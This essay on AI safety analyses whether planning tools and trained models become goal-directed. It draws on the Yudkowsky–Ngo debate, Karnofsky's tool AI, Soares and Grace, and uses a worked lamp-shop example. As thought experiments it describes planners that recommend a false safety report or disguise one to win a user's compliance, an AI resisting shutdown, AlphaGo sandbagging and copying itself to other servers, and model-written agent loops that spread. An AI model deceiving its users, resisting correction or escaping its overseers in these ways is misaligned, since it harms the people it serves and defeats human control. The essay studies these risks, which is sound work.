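| Close the rival's shop with a false safety report | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

If the program scores plans only on success, it recommends the false report. A plan picked at random would have been harmful only two times in five. The program has no stake in the sale and no grudge against the rival. If it also subtracts harm from each plan's score, it recommends selling online.

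Scoring side effects works here because the program counts all of them. If it counted only harm to the seller's own customers, the false report would score 0.90 again and rank first. Scoring side effects also fails if she demands too much. If she requires at least a 75% chance of selling every lamp, only the two dishonest plans remain, and subtracting harm just makes the program choose the fire warning over the false report.

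The example assumes that the most effective plans are the harmful ones, which a critic would dispute. One commenter on the dialogue supported this assumption by arguing that people have already put a lot of effort into improving the things they care about, so a plan that does far better than usual probably sacrifices something that nobody told the planner to protect. That seems plausible for selling lamps, since shopkeepers tried the honest methods long ago. It is less convincing for medicine, where a new drug can work better than the old one and have fewer side effects.

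Another commenter suggested narrowing Wentworth's claim about "most" plans, so that it says only that most *simple* plans that work rely on a powerful consequentialist. For every plan to build a machine that can work out how to do a task and let it do so, there is another plan that lists everything the machine would have done. The second plan involves no such machine, but it may be enormously longer. On this version, the argument is strongest for tasks where the difference in length is greatest. Someone replied that the word "simple" may not be needed, because a finite set of plans may not include the enormously long ones. In an infinite set, "most" has no meaning until each plan is given a weight, and the weighting will already favour simple plans.

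### Following a plan and being shown one

In the 2021 debate, Ngo suggested that an AI might be less dangerous if it solved intellectual problems instead of trying to achieve outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever the programmers call it. If a program designs a microscopic machine, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the program sends the DNA sequence straight to a laboratory or a person reads it and types it into an email.

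Ngo asked why a planner couldn't be non-consequentialist about the plans it produced. Yudkowsky thought this was like asking for water that isn't wet, because a plan is a path through time to some result. He had sometimes told people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever will lead to the most paperclips. It would have no mind, but anyone who acted on its outputs would be in danger.

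It's true that every output has effects, but it doesn't follow that the program takes them into account. Karnofsky's formula is ambiguous about this. A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* asked whether the prediction function should suppose that people carry out the action or only that the computation outputs it. There are then two possible planners:

scores following: choose the *a* that makes E[*U* | do(user follows *a*)] highest

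scores displaying: choose the *a* that makes E[*U* | do(program displays *a*)] highest

The two route finders in the traffic example differed in much the same way. The difference matters more when the program can choose its words. Suppose both planners count only the sale of the 200 lamps, and the shopkeeper cannot sell them all unless she follows the plan.

| What the program displays | Chance she follows it | Score for following | Score for displaying |
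|---|---|---|---|
| Sell online as well | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.495 |
| Make a false safety report about the rival | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| The same report, described as a routine form | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.810 |

The planner that scores displaying a plan will choose the misleading description, because she would refuse the honest one. The planner that scores following the plan gives both descriptions 0.90, so it has no reason to prefer the misleading one. Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to trick anybody therefore holds only for the second planner, though even that planner recommends a false safety report.

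A reader of the 2012 exchange had suggested building this kind of planner on purpose. The designer would replace the real user in the program's model of the world with an imaginary one who always does as he is told. The program would then gain nothing by persuading anybody. If someone asked it how to be happy, it might recommend taking drugs, but it would do so openly and the person could say no.

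Ngo proposed something similar in 2021, a planner that works out how to get from a given situation, real or hypothetical, to a given goal. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a planner might be somewhat safer. He doubted that training would reliably produce one, and compared training to natural selection, which rewarded reproduction without producing animals that care explicitly about their genetic fitness. He also thought that some plans that would kill the operators in a hypothetical situation would kill them in the real one, and that somebody could easily give the planner a description of the actual world and connect its output to machinery. He accepted that printing a plan differs from carrying it out, but said the difference was one line of code.

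### Plans that contain agents

Nate Soares, who moderated the 2021 debate, pointed out in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* that for many tasks, a full plan written in advance would be as unmanageable as Yudkowsky's book of regulations, because the right next step depends on what has happened so far. Suppose a cure requires ten experiments in a row, each with three possible results. A complete plan would have to choose 29,524 experiments, one for every possible sequence of earlier results, although the laboratory would carry out only ten of them. Real research would be even harder to plan, since a surprising result may force scientists to rethink what they are looking for, and the planner would have to do that rethinking even for surprises that never happen.

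Soares described reasoners as a way of compressing plans, since "do an experiment, think about the result, and decide what to do next" is far shorter than a plan that covers every possible result. He concluded that a planner can produce only four kinds of output for a task like this. It can report that it found no plan, or it can run out of time or memory. It can recommend running some reasoner as events unfold, which people must then make sure is safe. Or it can ask for fresh observations at every step and return one small, probably unintelligible action at a time. In that last case the planner is effectively running the project, and calling it an oracle offers no protection.

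He allowed that some hard tasks might be exceptions. He wrote that cancer might be curable through a huge amount of fast trial and error, and he accepted that people could compress some plans without a full reasoner.

A planner without goals may recommend creating something that has them. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a fictional language model that does this. The model has better intuition than any human ever has, but it has no wants and no memory between runs, and each run is equivalent to about ten seconds of human thought. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When he asks for a better way, it writes a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it for code to implement each one, and then run all the code.

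This small loop behaves like an agent because it has a stated goal and would try one route after another to reach it. The model that wrote it has only answered a question. In the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. If he had run it, it might have crashed or placed a dozen orders for paperclips. The author also imagines one run of the model noticing that the attempts are uncoordinated and suggesting that they keep track of the time. Later runs copy the program to other computers, record what has worked, and shut down the copies that are wasting effort. Eventually a population of programs is pursuing paperclips, although nobody trained the model to pursue them.

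The author thinks the danger comes from how good the model is at finding what works (the "optimality" of the title), and an agent is just one of the things that work. Telling the model not to call itself doesn't help, because it can suggest calling a different model. The later part of the story is only a thought experiment, and it depends on a long series of things going right for the programs. The first step is much easier to believe, because the model needs to know only that a program can query a model and run the code it gets back.

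That first step alone creates a problem for Karnofsky's scheme, because separating calculation from execution does not keep agents out if the text on the screen is itself a program. The scheme still provides some protection, though. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* notes that the user found it easy not to run the code, and that it would probably have been harder if an intelligent agent had been trying to get him to run it. The paper also stops short of calling the model entirely non-consequentialist, because the model had to estimate what the program would do in order to write it, so its answer contained at least fragments of reasoning about consequences.

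### Ngo's substitution test

Ngo answered the dialogue by suggesting that we replace "cure cancer" with other tasks, such as winning a chess game against a grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company, and taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, because programs beat grandmasters without acquiring any power over the world. Ngo thought it very likely fails for the poem too, and guessed that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede that it works for taking over the galaxy. But the wording is identical in every case, so the argument alone doesn't show whether curing cancer is more like winning at chess or taking over the galaxy.

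The most common answer was that chess programs are safe because they can output only chess moves. Their designers can describe every option and define exactly what counts as winning. A general planner asked to make sure a player beats a grandmaster would have options besides chess moves. One commenter imagined it telling the player to ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid, to hint that the player knows about the grandmaster's affair. The poem is also a doubtful case on this view, because people decide whether a poem is great, and manipulating them might be easier than writing a great poem.

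Another commenter proposed that a task's danger depends on how difficult it is and how connected it is to the rest of the world. Chess is easy for a computer and isolated, the Riemann hypothesis is difficult but isolated, and founding a company is difficult and connected. Ngo thought this made sense, but asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Someone suggested that outwitting business competitors is only a small step from outwitting people in general, but nobody claimed to know the threshold.

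Several people objected that even playing chess would be dangerous if the player were a powerful enough optimiser. Ngo replied that this was beside the point, since such a machine would be dangerous whatever it was doing. He was asking whether the first AI that could do a given task would need to be much of an agent. That question is about general ability and doesn't depend on what is in the plans.

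The test seems to refute the argument as a claim about difficult tasks in general. The argument needs a further premise about the options that the search covers. If they include harmful means and the score does not reflect the harm, selecting for success does not exclude those means and may favour them. This is true of the five lamp plans but not of chess moves, since no move on the board can hurt anybody.

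### Reading the plan first

In Karnofsky's scheme, the user can inspect a plan before following it. But Raemon and Wentworth write that she may be unable to tell a harmful plan from a harmless one, and that if harmless plans that work are rare, she may have to read an enormous number to find one. Training the planner to produce only plans that look reasonable might not help, because a harmful plan can look reasonable too.

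The comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* include a long dispute about the second limit. One commenter thought it hardly mattered whether one plan in a hundred was good or one in ten billion. Their reasoning was that picking out a good plan takes about 7 bits in the first case and 33 in the second, and that anyone who can recognise good plans can train a network to imitate their judgement, then train the planner to produce plans the network rates highly.

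A critic replied that if one plan in a hundred million is good and each takes ten hours to evaluate, a reviewer would have to read for more than 100,000 years before she could expect to find a good one. The first commenter answered that she doesn't have to wait for a good plan. Researchers had already trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked more like one, and similar comparisons can guide a planner long before it produces a good plan. The critic agreed that this would help but doubted that it would work for every task, since self-driving cars that never crash are still hard to build even though crashes are easy to recognize.

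A third commenter was more worried about mistakes in the evaluation. Suppose the checker approves one in a million bad plans. If there are a hundred bad plans for every good one, about 10,000 good plans will pass for each bad one. If there are 10⁵⁰ bad plans for every good one, about 10⁴⁴ bad plans will pass for each good one. Repeated checks would solve this if their errors were independent, and nine would bring the ratio back to 10,000 good plans for each bad one. But a bad plan that passes the first check may well pass the others for the same reason.

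How much inspection can achieve therefore depends heavily on the task. A computer can check every step of a formal proof without knowing anything about the world, and in 2021 Yudkowsky agreed that it would probably be much easier to build a superhuman theorem-prover that wasn't an agent. But to check a plan for selling lamps, the shopkeeper has to forecast what customers, rivals and the council will do. She can at least ask for a plan one week at a time, and change what she asks for when she sees what the first week has done. One commenter observed that the usual argument assumes a fixed objective, whereas people often change their minds about what they want during something that takes months, such as finding a new job.

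### Restricting the search

Designers can also control which plans the program considers and what it models. One commenter on the dialogue imagined a computer with unlimited processing power that tries every arrangement of up to 100 atoms and looks for the smallest one that works as a particular electronic switch. It would simulate each arrangement alone in a vacuum. A molecule that made people careless about the risks of AI would not score higher for doing so, because the simulation contains no people. That protection would disappear if the program simulated the molecule's effects on the whole world. The limit on atoms also matters, because a large enough arrangement could be a computer running an AI.

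The kind of output a planner is allowed to produce also matters. Suppose it can recommend only a chemical mixture to inject into a cancer patient. A mixture containing tiny robots that seize control of society to fund research would technically be a solution, but it would need a huge number of parts to work together. Simpler mistakes are much more likely, such as a drug that kills both the cancer and the patient. If the output is instead a computer program that will run on a server, the program can't treat anybody directly. It would have to gain influence over people or equipment before it could cure anything, and gaining more influence from there is a smaller step.

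In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) complained that studies of very capable AI usually imagine it as the mind of a rational agent, which was originally an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative form of general intelligence. People could restrict each narrow service's search separately, but services that are harmless individually might still form a goal-directed system together.

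Restricting a planner can rule out useful plans as well as harmful ones. If the shopkeeper allows her planner to recommend only a price between £10 and £20, it can't recommend making a false safety report, but it also can't recommend selling online, and there may be no price at which she sells 200 lamps. The commenter who described the chemical mixture expected people to build broader systems anyway because they would be worth so much money.

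### Wanting a result and recommending one

If the shopkeeper became more suspicious, only the lamp planner that scores displaying would respond. It would search for a new way to describe the false report so that she would accept it. The planner that scores following would print exactly what it printed before, because her reaction isn't part of its calculation. By the test that separated the route finders, it has no goal about what happens in her shop, even though it works out which plan would sell the most lamps. A tool that produces plans can therefore be free of goals of that kind, as Karnofsky thought.

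But whether a planner wants anything doesn't determine whether its plans are safe to follow. The planner that scores following a plan has no interest in the sale, yet it recommends ruining the rival. A lamp wholesaler who visits the shop does have an interest in the sale, and he might advise her to start selling online. She has reason to check his figures, but of the plans in the table, his would still sell the most lamps without seriously harming anyone.

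## Does general ability bring goal-directedness with it?

The lamp planner that scores the results of following a plan has no goal about the shop because a programmer left the effects of displaying the plan out of its score. Nobody writes a score like that into a trained network. Training adjusts the network until it does well, and its developers then have to find out how it works. So even if a very capable machine could lack goals, the ones people train might acquire goals along with their abilities.

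Ngo and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2021 debate on how likely general ability is to bring goal-directedness with it. Ngo found it plausible that people would build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less "agentic", by which he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods. Yudkowsky expected understanding and agency to arrive together, but this was a prediction about what training would find first. He ruled out very little in principle, and said that somebody with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5.

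### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky compared the problem to training a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Its developers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they couldn't remove the ability just by training it only on red ones, because steering and braking don't depend on the paint. He thought that proving theorems, doing science and getting one's way in the world also have a lot in common, though this is harder to see.

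Yudkowsky's main evidence that abilities can spread to new tasks was the human brain, which has regions for vision and movement but none for designing cars. Natural selection favored people who could chip handaxes and outwit their rivals, and the same genes turned out to be good enough for building nuclear power plants. When he and Ngo resumed their debate, Yudkowsky argued that abilities could spread this far because the structure that makes a brain's parts work together is simple, even though the brain is large, and a simple structure can apply to new cases that share few details with the old ones.

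Yudkowsky described that structure as a search for an input that leads, through its effects on the world, to a high-scoring result. The sign of such a search is that a system reaches the same result from different starting points. For example, a person finds food in one environment and finds it again when put in a different one. He concluded that something in her must effectively be searching for movements that end in food.

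In a later conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky applied the same test to a blender. They agreed that a blender may be very good at blending apples without having that goal. But Yudkowsky would say that a blender probably had some consequentialism in it if it spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, broke into the produce drawer and blended the apples it found there, and did this in several houses.

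The test is good at detecting goal-directedness in the sense of steering towards an outcome. Passing it is weaker evidence of search, because a thermostat and the cat in Yudkowsky's own example would pass too. The evidence for search gets stronger as the starting points become more varied, because a set of stored responses would have to cover them all. Yudkowsky raised this difficulty with the book of regulations.

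The red-car comparison also assumes that mathematics is as close to taking over the world as driving red cars is to driving blue ones, which its opponents dispute. A system that can drive red cars can drive blue ones because paint makes no difference to driving, but nobody would expect it to fly a helicopter. Ngo was asking whether going from mathematics to taking over the world is like the first case or the second.

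Yudkowsky thought that people who don't know what theorem-proving requires will imagine it to be more separate from other abilities than it is. Ngo replied that ignorance can also make people lump together abilities that have different mechanisms. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who had never heard of eyes, ears or the parts of the brain that serve them would be more likely to assume that any mind that sees can also hear. Both biases seem real, but we can't tell from this which is larger in this case.

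Ngo also asked what separates a superhuman chess program from a machine that could colonise the galaxy. Part of Yudkowsky's answer was generality, which comes from being able to learn new domains. He later told Alexander what AlphaGo might do if it were more of a consequentialist about Go. It might lose on purpose to tempt people into more games, exploit a security flaw to copy itself to other servers and play there, or rewrite its own code and test whether it won more often. A program that searched the game tree by brute force, on an impossibly fast computer, would do none of these things. It would be a purer consequentialist than AlphaGo, but over the same narrow domain, so a stronger search does not by itself give a program a broader goal.

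### Where human drives come from

Ngo's case began with the difference between how people evolved and how developers train networks. He thought that people pursue goals because of their evolved emotions and reward signals, and that an AI without these would be much safer but not much worse at recognising patterns. Our ancestors had to move around all day to survive, and they lived in groups where seeking power was often an advantage. Developers don't need to recreate those conditions to teach a network mathematics.

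He also pointed to a "genomic bottleneck". Genes pass on hardly any of what parents know, so each child has to learn about the world again, and evolution therefore favoured people who were good at unfamiliar tasks. Yudkowsky's conversation with Alexander includes an estimate of the bottleneck's size. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes. If 90% of that is junk, and a tenth of the rest governs the brain's wiring, only 7.5 megabytes are left for a brain with about 100 trillion connections. Networks face no such bottleneck, because developers can copy everything a network has learned.

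Yudkowsky accepted that the bottleneck and the struggle to survive had both made humans more agentic. He also broadly agreed with Ngo's inference that, because evolution hardly optimised brains for science, it should be easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that matches him at taking over the world. But he thought Ngo would overestimate the difference in difficulty until Ngo knew what the two abilities have in common.

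Ngo suggested a more precise question. If developers are training an AI to design microscopic machines, how much extra reward would it get from starting to model humans, compared with becoming a better engineer? If modelling humans adds little, training is unlikely to produce it. Yudkowsky answered that evolution never rewarded anyone for building a nuclear power plant, yet people can build them. Ngo thought this had happened only because every generation had to learn new goals, and confirmed to Soares that he was again referring to the genomic bottleneck. They left unresolved how much of human generality is a peculiarity of how we evolved.

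The comparison with other animals can also be read in two ways. Yudkowsky considered whether an AI might design tiny machines as a beaver builds dams, with specialised skills and no general ability to learn. He noted that no animal has evolved to dig up iron ore, smelt it and make itself iron claws, however useful they would be. Ngo replied that evolution has great difficulty producing some things that are easy for engineers, such as a wheel that spins, and that animals might have got much further with a little help from people. An AI with gaps in its abilities could likewise be very useful if people filled the gaps.

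Ngo's argument is good evidence that an AI could lack hunger, ambition and the other drives that humans inherited from their ancestors. It doesn't show that an AI could have no goals, because some tasks may require them regardless of the system's history. Yudkowsky complained that removing five reasons something might go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain.

### From theorems to companies

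Ngo and Yudkowsky compared tasks to try to find where those harder reasons begin. They thought theorem-proving was the task most likely to be possible without much agency. Human mathematicians pursue goals, because they prove smaller results on the way to larger ones, and a machine would also need some way to decide which steps to try. Yudkowsky suggested that a network could supply memorised patterns while an outer program like AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, directed the search. The steps have consequences only in the sense that one line of a proof makes another available, so the system doesn't need to predict what will happen when somebody reads the proof.

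Analysing existing data requires a model of the real world. In Yudkowsky and Ngo's example, an AI is given a file of results from a particle collider it neither built nor ran, and has to explain them by forming hypotheses about what caused them. If the shopkeeper gave such a program her old sales records, it might infer that customers stop buying lamps when the clocks go forward. But the records will stay the same whatever the program does, so it doesn't have to predict the effects of its own choices. Yudkowsky agreed that this removes an important part of the problem, and that an AI restricted to such work would be more dangerous than one that did pure mathematics but perhaps less dangerous than one that ran experiments.

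To design an experiment, a system has to choose an action based on its predicted effects. Suppose lamp sales have fallen, and the shopkeeper thinks it equally likely that her display is bad or that a rival has cut his prices. She could move the lamps to the window for a week. If the display is the problem, sales will rise with probability 0.9, and if the rival is, with probability 0.2. Or she could stay open an hour later, which would raise sales with probability 0.5 either way. After a week of later opening, her best guess about the cause would still be right only half the time. After moving the lamps, it would be right 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 85% of the time. A program that recommends moving the lamps for this reason is selecting its output by its predicted effect on what she will learn.

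Running a company takes much more, and Ngo listed coherence over long periods, long-term memory, motivation, and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). A manager also has to forecast how staff, customers and rivals will react to her decisions, and notice when her own plan is failing. She has to include herself in her model of the world, while the program with the sales records could leave itself out.

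Ngo saw these differences as matters of degree. He said good science requires some ability to reason about causing things, but far less than a chief executive needs, and training data might determine how much a system gets. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than whether the system had the necessary machinery at all. He compared this to the 16th century, when supplying one mRNA vaccine would have been about as hard as supplying a hundred million.

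Ngo then imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might reason very well about them but forget what it was doing if someone ran it for a month, because it had never needed a long memory. Yudkowsky thought such limits were sensible but wouldn't rely on them. He recalled a network that had been trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and could handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase, and Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised by a hundredfold one. With a hundredfold increase, a system trained on three-hour tasks would keep going for 300 hours, or more than 12 days.

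So the series does contain a real change when the system starts to choose actions for their effects, well before it does anything like running a company. But a system that designs experiments could be a consequentialist only about what one week's test will reveal. Whether it would also have a goal that lasts from one task to the next depends on what long tasks require.

### Long projects and wanting

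In 2023, people were pointing out that language models didn't seem to want much, and asking when those who had predicted goal-directed AI would change their minds. Soares (2023) replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that the models were also bad at long projects, such as large and novel feats of engineering, and that this weakness and their apparent lack of wants were more or less the same fact.

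He used "wanting" in what he called the behaviourist sense, which is close to "goal-directed" as defined earlier and implies nothing about feelings. He argued that long plans keep running into obstacles, so a system that completes them must keep noticing what has gone wrong, finding a way round it, and returning to the same target. A system that switched to a new target at every obstacle would rarely reach its original one.

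Recovering from setbacks matters more in longer projects. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of causing a problem that would ruin the project if left unsolved. A program that ignores these problems will finish 59% of five-step projects but only about 0.5% of 50-step projects. A program that can solve 90% of the problems will finish 61% of the 50-step projects. People who select programs for success at long tasks will therefore select strongly for the ability to recover from setbacks.

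Soares added that the target need not be the one the developers intended. Natural selection favored reproduction, but people ended up wanting food, warmth and admiring friends, and they later invented birth control. He thought a capable AI would probably end up with a similarly messy set of wants, and that it would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

Critics mostly objected to this last part. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one commenter considered a system that is good at answering "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" It may answer just as well when someone changes X to Y. If so, the system is skilled at working out what actions lead to, and its user chooses the goal. The commenter thought that Soares had moved between two meanings of "want". In the weaker sense, anything that completes a long task wanted to complete it, more or less by definition.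 The danger depends on the stronger sense, in which users can't change what the system wants, and its want gives it a reason to undermine their tests.

A defender of Soares replied that this changed the subject. According to the defender, Soares had claimed that a system couldn't do hard and varied long tasks without wanting anything at all, and had never denied that it could do X without wanting X. A person who answers a question about how to destroy the world doesn't want to destroy it, but she probably has some other goal that answering serves.

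That seems true of people, but it assumes that a machine's skill must serve some further goal, as a person's does. Another commenter distinguished being able to pursue goals from having a goal, and wrote that optimisation can be a useful subroutine without being the program's outermost loop. Someone else compared many human wants to a business that makes apple pies. The business forms when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, and nothing in it tries to keep the pie-making going. A reader objected that the owners have more lasting goals, such as money and status. Even so, the example shows that something can pursue an aim competently for years without protecting that aim.

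A later reviewer of the essay thought its main point was correct but obvious, and listed three ways long tasks might still be done safely. A system good at long tasks could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to put integrity first when it conflicts with the system's other goals. People could design the system's goals so that betraying its operators never looked attractive. Or they could decline to build such systems and stay involved at each stage. All three are consistent with a connection between long tasks and steering.

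There is a little evidence on the connection itself. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success at long tasks. It compares AI agents' scores on small artificial tests of these traits with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. Scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, where 1 would be perfect. These results are preliminary. They fit Soares's argument, but better models tend to be better at nearly everything, so two abilities can rise together without either depending on the other. The adaptability test also measures how well a system gets round obstacles to a goal somebody gave it, and Soares's critics never disputed that systems could do this.

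### Pressure towards coherence

Another argument for expecting goals is that inconsistent choices waste resources. Yudkowsky asked Ngo to imagine trading five apples for something on Monday, trading it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trading the oranges for four apples. Each trade might look reasonable, but together they lose an apple. According to several theorems, an agent can avoid such losses only if its choices fit some utility function. Yudkowsky inferred that training which removes these losses will make a system's parts work toward the same ends. Soares compared a plan that reaches a distant target to a laser. He wrote that the theorems suggest such a plan must be focused on something but don't identify what that is.

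Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had argued that coherence does not imply having goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument in three steps: any behaviour maximises some utility function, not all behaviour is goal-directed, and so maximising a utility function does not imply that a system is goal-directed. The utility function that made a screwdriver look like a perfect maximiser is enough to establish the first step.

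Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepted the logic but not the conclusion people drew from it, arguing that a theorem can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without making any impossible. Grace also argued that behaviour an outsider could interpret as coherent may come from conflicting preferences, and that the conflict creates pressure to change.

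In one of her examples, a bot signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a membership whose extra classes she can't attend. The bot may have wanted exactly this series of deals, so nobody could prove from them that anything was wrong. But if it has three preferences, for a membership, for a better membership and for saving money, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards. If it can notice this and correct itself, its future behaviour will change.

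Grace expected such corrections to make systems more goal-directed on average. A creature that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen is more likely to settle on a fixed rate of twelve than to develop an unrelated desire. Once its rate is fixed, it stops undoing its own work, so it moves the world further in the direction it already favoured. Pressure towards goal-directedness can also come from the people who build or choose a system, or from competition with more coherent rivals.

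She noted that this pressure can't be overwhelming, since humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make choices that no utility function fits. The pressure also acts only on preferences that already exist. A calculator has none that could conflict, so no amount of this internal pressure would give it a goal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary from the research group that published Grace's essay, likewise holds that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness. Her argument is a good reason to expect an AI with muddled goals to become more effective at pursuing them, but a much weaker reason to expect an AI without goals to acquire them.

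Ngo objected that Yudkowsky's whole approach relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction. He thought Yudkowsky had done the same in his earlier writing on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself. AI then advanced a long way by other means, mainly larger networks and more computing power. Yudkowsky replied that this had not refuted his arguments about self-improvement, because they concerned what would happen later. He agreed that another such surprise was possible, but denied that anyone was entitled to expect one that happened to make AI safe.

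### What a general agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General Agents Contain World Models*, proved a theorem about one link between ability and internal structure. It concerns agents that take a goal as an input and then act. The goals can have several parts to complete in order, and the number of parts is the goal's depth. Suppose that for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that anything could have. Then its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

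√[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a sticky door 70% of the time. It can aim to press the button ten times and have the door open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times, and its first move shows which goal it has chosen. When *k* is 6, the door will open more than *k* times with probability 0.65, so a competent robot chooses "more". When *k* is 7, that probability falls to 0.38, so it chooses "at most". An observer who sees the robot switch at 7 can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten, even if nobody can find that figure anywhere in the robot. Longer goals give a better estimate. If the robot always does as well as possible, the formula limits the error to 0.065 at a goal depth of 101 and to 0.0065 at 10,001.

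The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can see, and that its rules don't change. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other, so that it can keep returning to the same state. It must also do well on all goals up to some depth greater than one. An agent concerned only with its next step needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is, so its choices needn't reveal a model of the world.

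For agents that meet these conditions, the result supports part of the red-car argument. The same facts about the door help with both opening it and keeping it shut, so an agent that has learned enough to do one has much of what it needs to do the other.

But the converse doesn't follow, because a system can have an excellent model of the world without pursuing any goal. A program might forecast the profit from every price the shopkeeper could charge and never choose one. The theorem is about what an agent knows if it can pursue any goal in a large set. It doesn't imply that the agent has a goal of its own. The robot in the example opens the door or keeps it shut as instructed, and its skill at both isn't evidence that it prefers either.

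### Mathematics after 2021

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Ngo had to guess how far a machine could get in mathematics without general ability. In 2024, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and that a geometry program had solved a fourth. Their combined score would have earned a silver medal. AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and looks for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. People first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days.

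AlphaProof's design is close to the one Yudkowsky had described, with a directed search around learned patterns. It searches hard, so it is an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But it chooses among steps in a proof and succeeds if Lean accepts the result, whatever effect the proof would have on its developers or anyone else. This is good evidence that a machine can do difficult mathematics without goals about the outside world, at least when somebody else decides what to prove.

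General models soon did well too. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a general language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the time limit for human contestants. OpenAI now reports that a later general model, GPT-6 Astra, is strong at research mathematics and at cyber tasks, which involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems.

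The best-known models can both prove theorems and break into computers, but this doesn't show that the red-car argument is right. We would expect models to combine these abilities whether or not the abilities depend on each other, because developers train general models on many kinds of material, including mathematics and computer code. Similarly, a school that teaches all its pupils French and swimming will produce pupils who can do both, even though learning one doesn't help with the other. Developers also have commercial reasons to put many abilities into one product.

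A better test would begin with a network trained only on formal proofs. Researchers could then train it on cyber tasks and measure how much training it needed to reach a given standard, compared with a similar network that had learned no mathematics. The two abilities would seem to share a great deal if it needed a tenth as much training, and little if it needed just as much. AlphaProof is not quite suitable for this test, because its language model had learned from other material before it began to practise proofs.

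Even a large saving would be evidence about shared abilities, not goals. To find out whether mathematical training had given the network a goal, researchers would have to look for something it tried to bring about unasked, and check whether it kept trying when they put obstacles in its way.

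## Are language models tools or agents?

A language model learns mathematics, programming and much else from one exercise. Its developers show the network a passage that somebody has already written, hide what comes next, and adjust the network so that it gives the true continuation a higher probability. Training lowers

loss = −Σ log P(next token | the text so far)

The correct next word adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the model gave it 0.9. A model trained only to predict the next word is a base model. The assistants and software agents that companies sell have had much more training.

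### Why a predictor looks like a tool

If the shopkeeper gives a base model the memo opening "We need the shelf empty by Friday, so the lamps will now cost", it will probably continue with a low price. If the memo begins "We want as much profit as possible", the price will probably be higher. If she deletes half of what the model wrote and inserts a plan to stop selling lamps, the model will carry on with that plan. The base model doesn't head for any particular result in the shop, whereas the square-root program returned to 1.414 when somebody overwrote its guess, and AlphaGo heads for a win from any position.

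Training does little to make a language model steer the world. The passages it is trained to predict existed before training began, so nothing it outputs can make them easier to predict, and steering the world therefore would not lower the loss.

A predictor can plan. The language model that chose "rabbit" before writing the rest of the line of verse was looking ahead, but only to the end of that line. One could also say that the model wants to predict accurately, just as one could say that the calculator wants to show the right product, but neither description helps us predict anything about the shop.

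A predictor can still write like someone with goals. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer janus, explains this by comparing the model to the laws of physics, which govern a burglar's movements but have no goals of their own. The essay calls the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. A simulacrum can have any goal and any level of skill that the model has learned to imitate, so one model can write both a swindler's letter and the reply from the honest clerk who catches him.

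### Goal agnosticism

*FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, by the LessWrong writer porby, bases a definition on a similar view. A goal-agnostic system has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, meaning that no useful description of it includes wants that hold whatever its input. There is also a negligible chance that randomly sampling its behaviour will produce a strong optimiser that resists correction. Simulators can meet both conditions.

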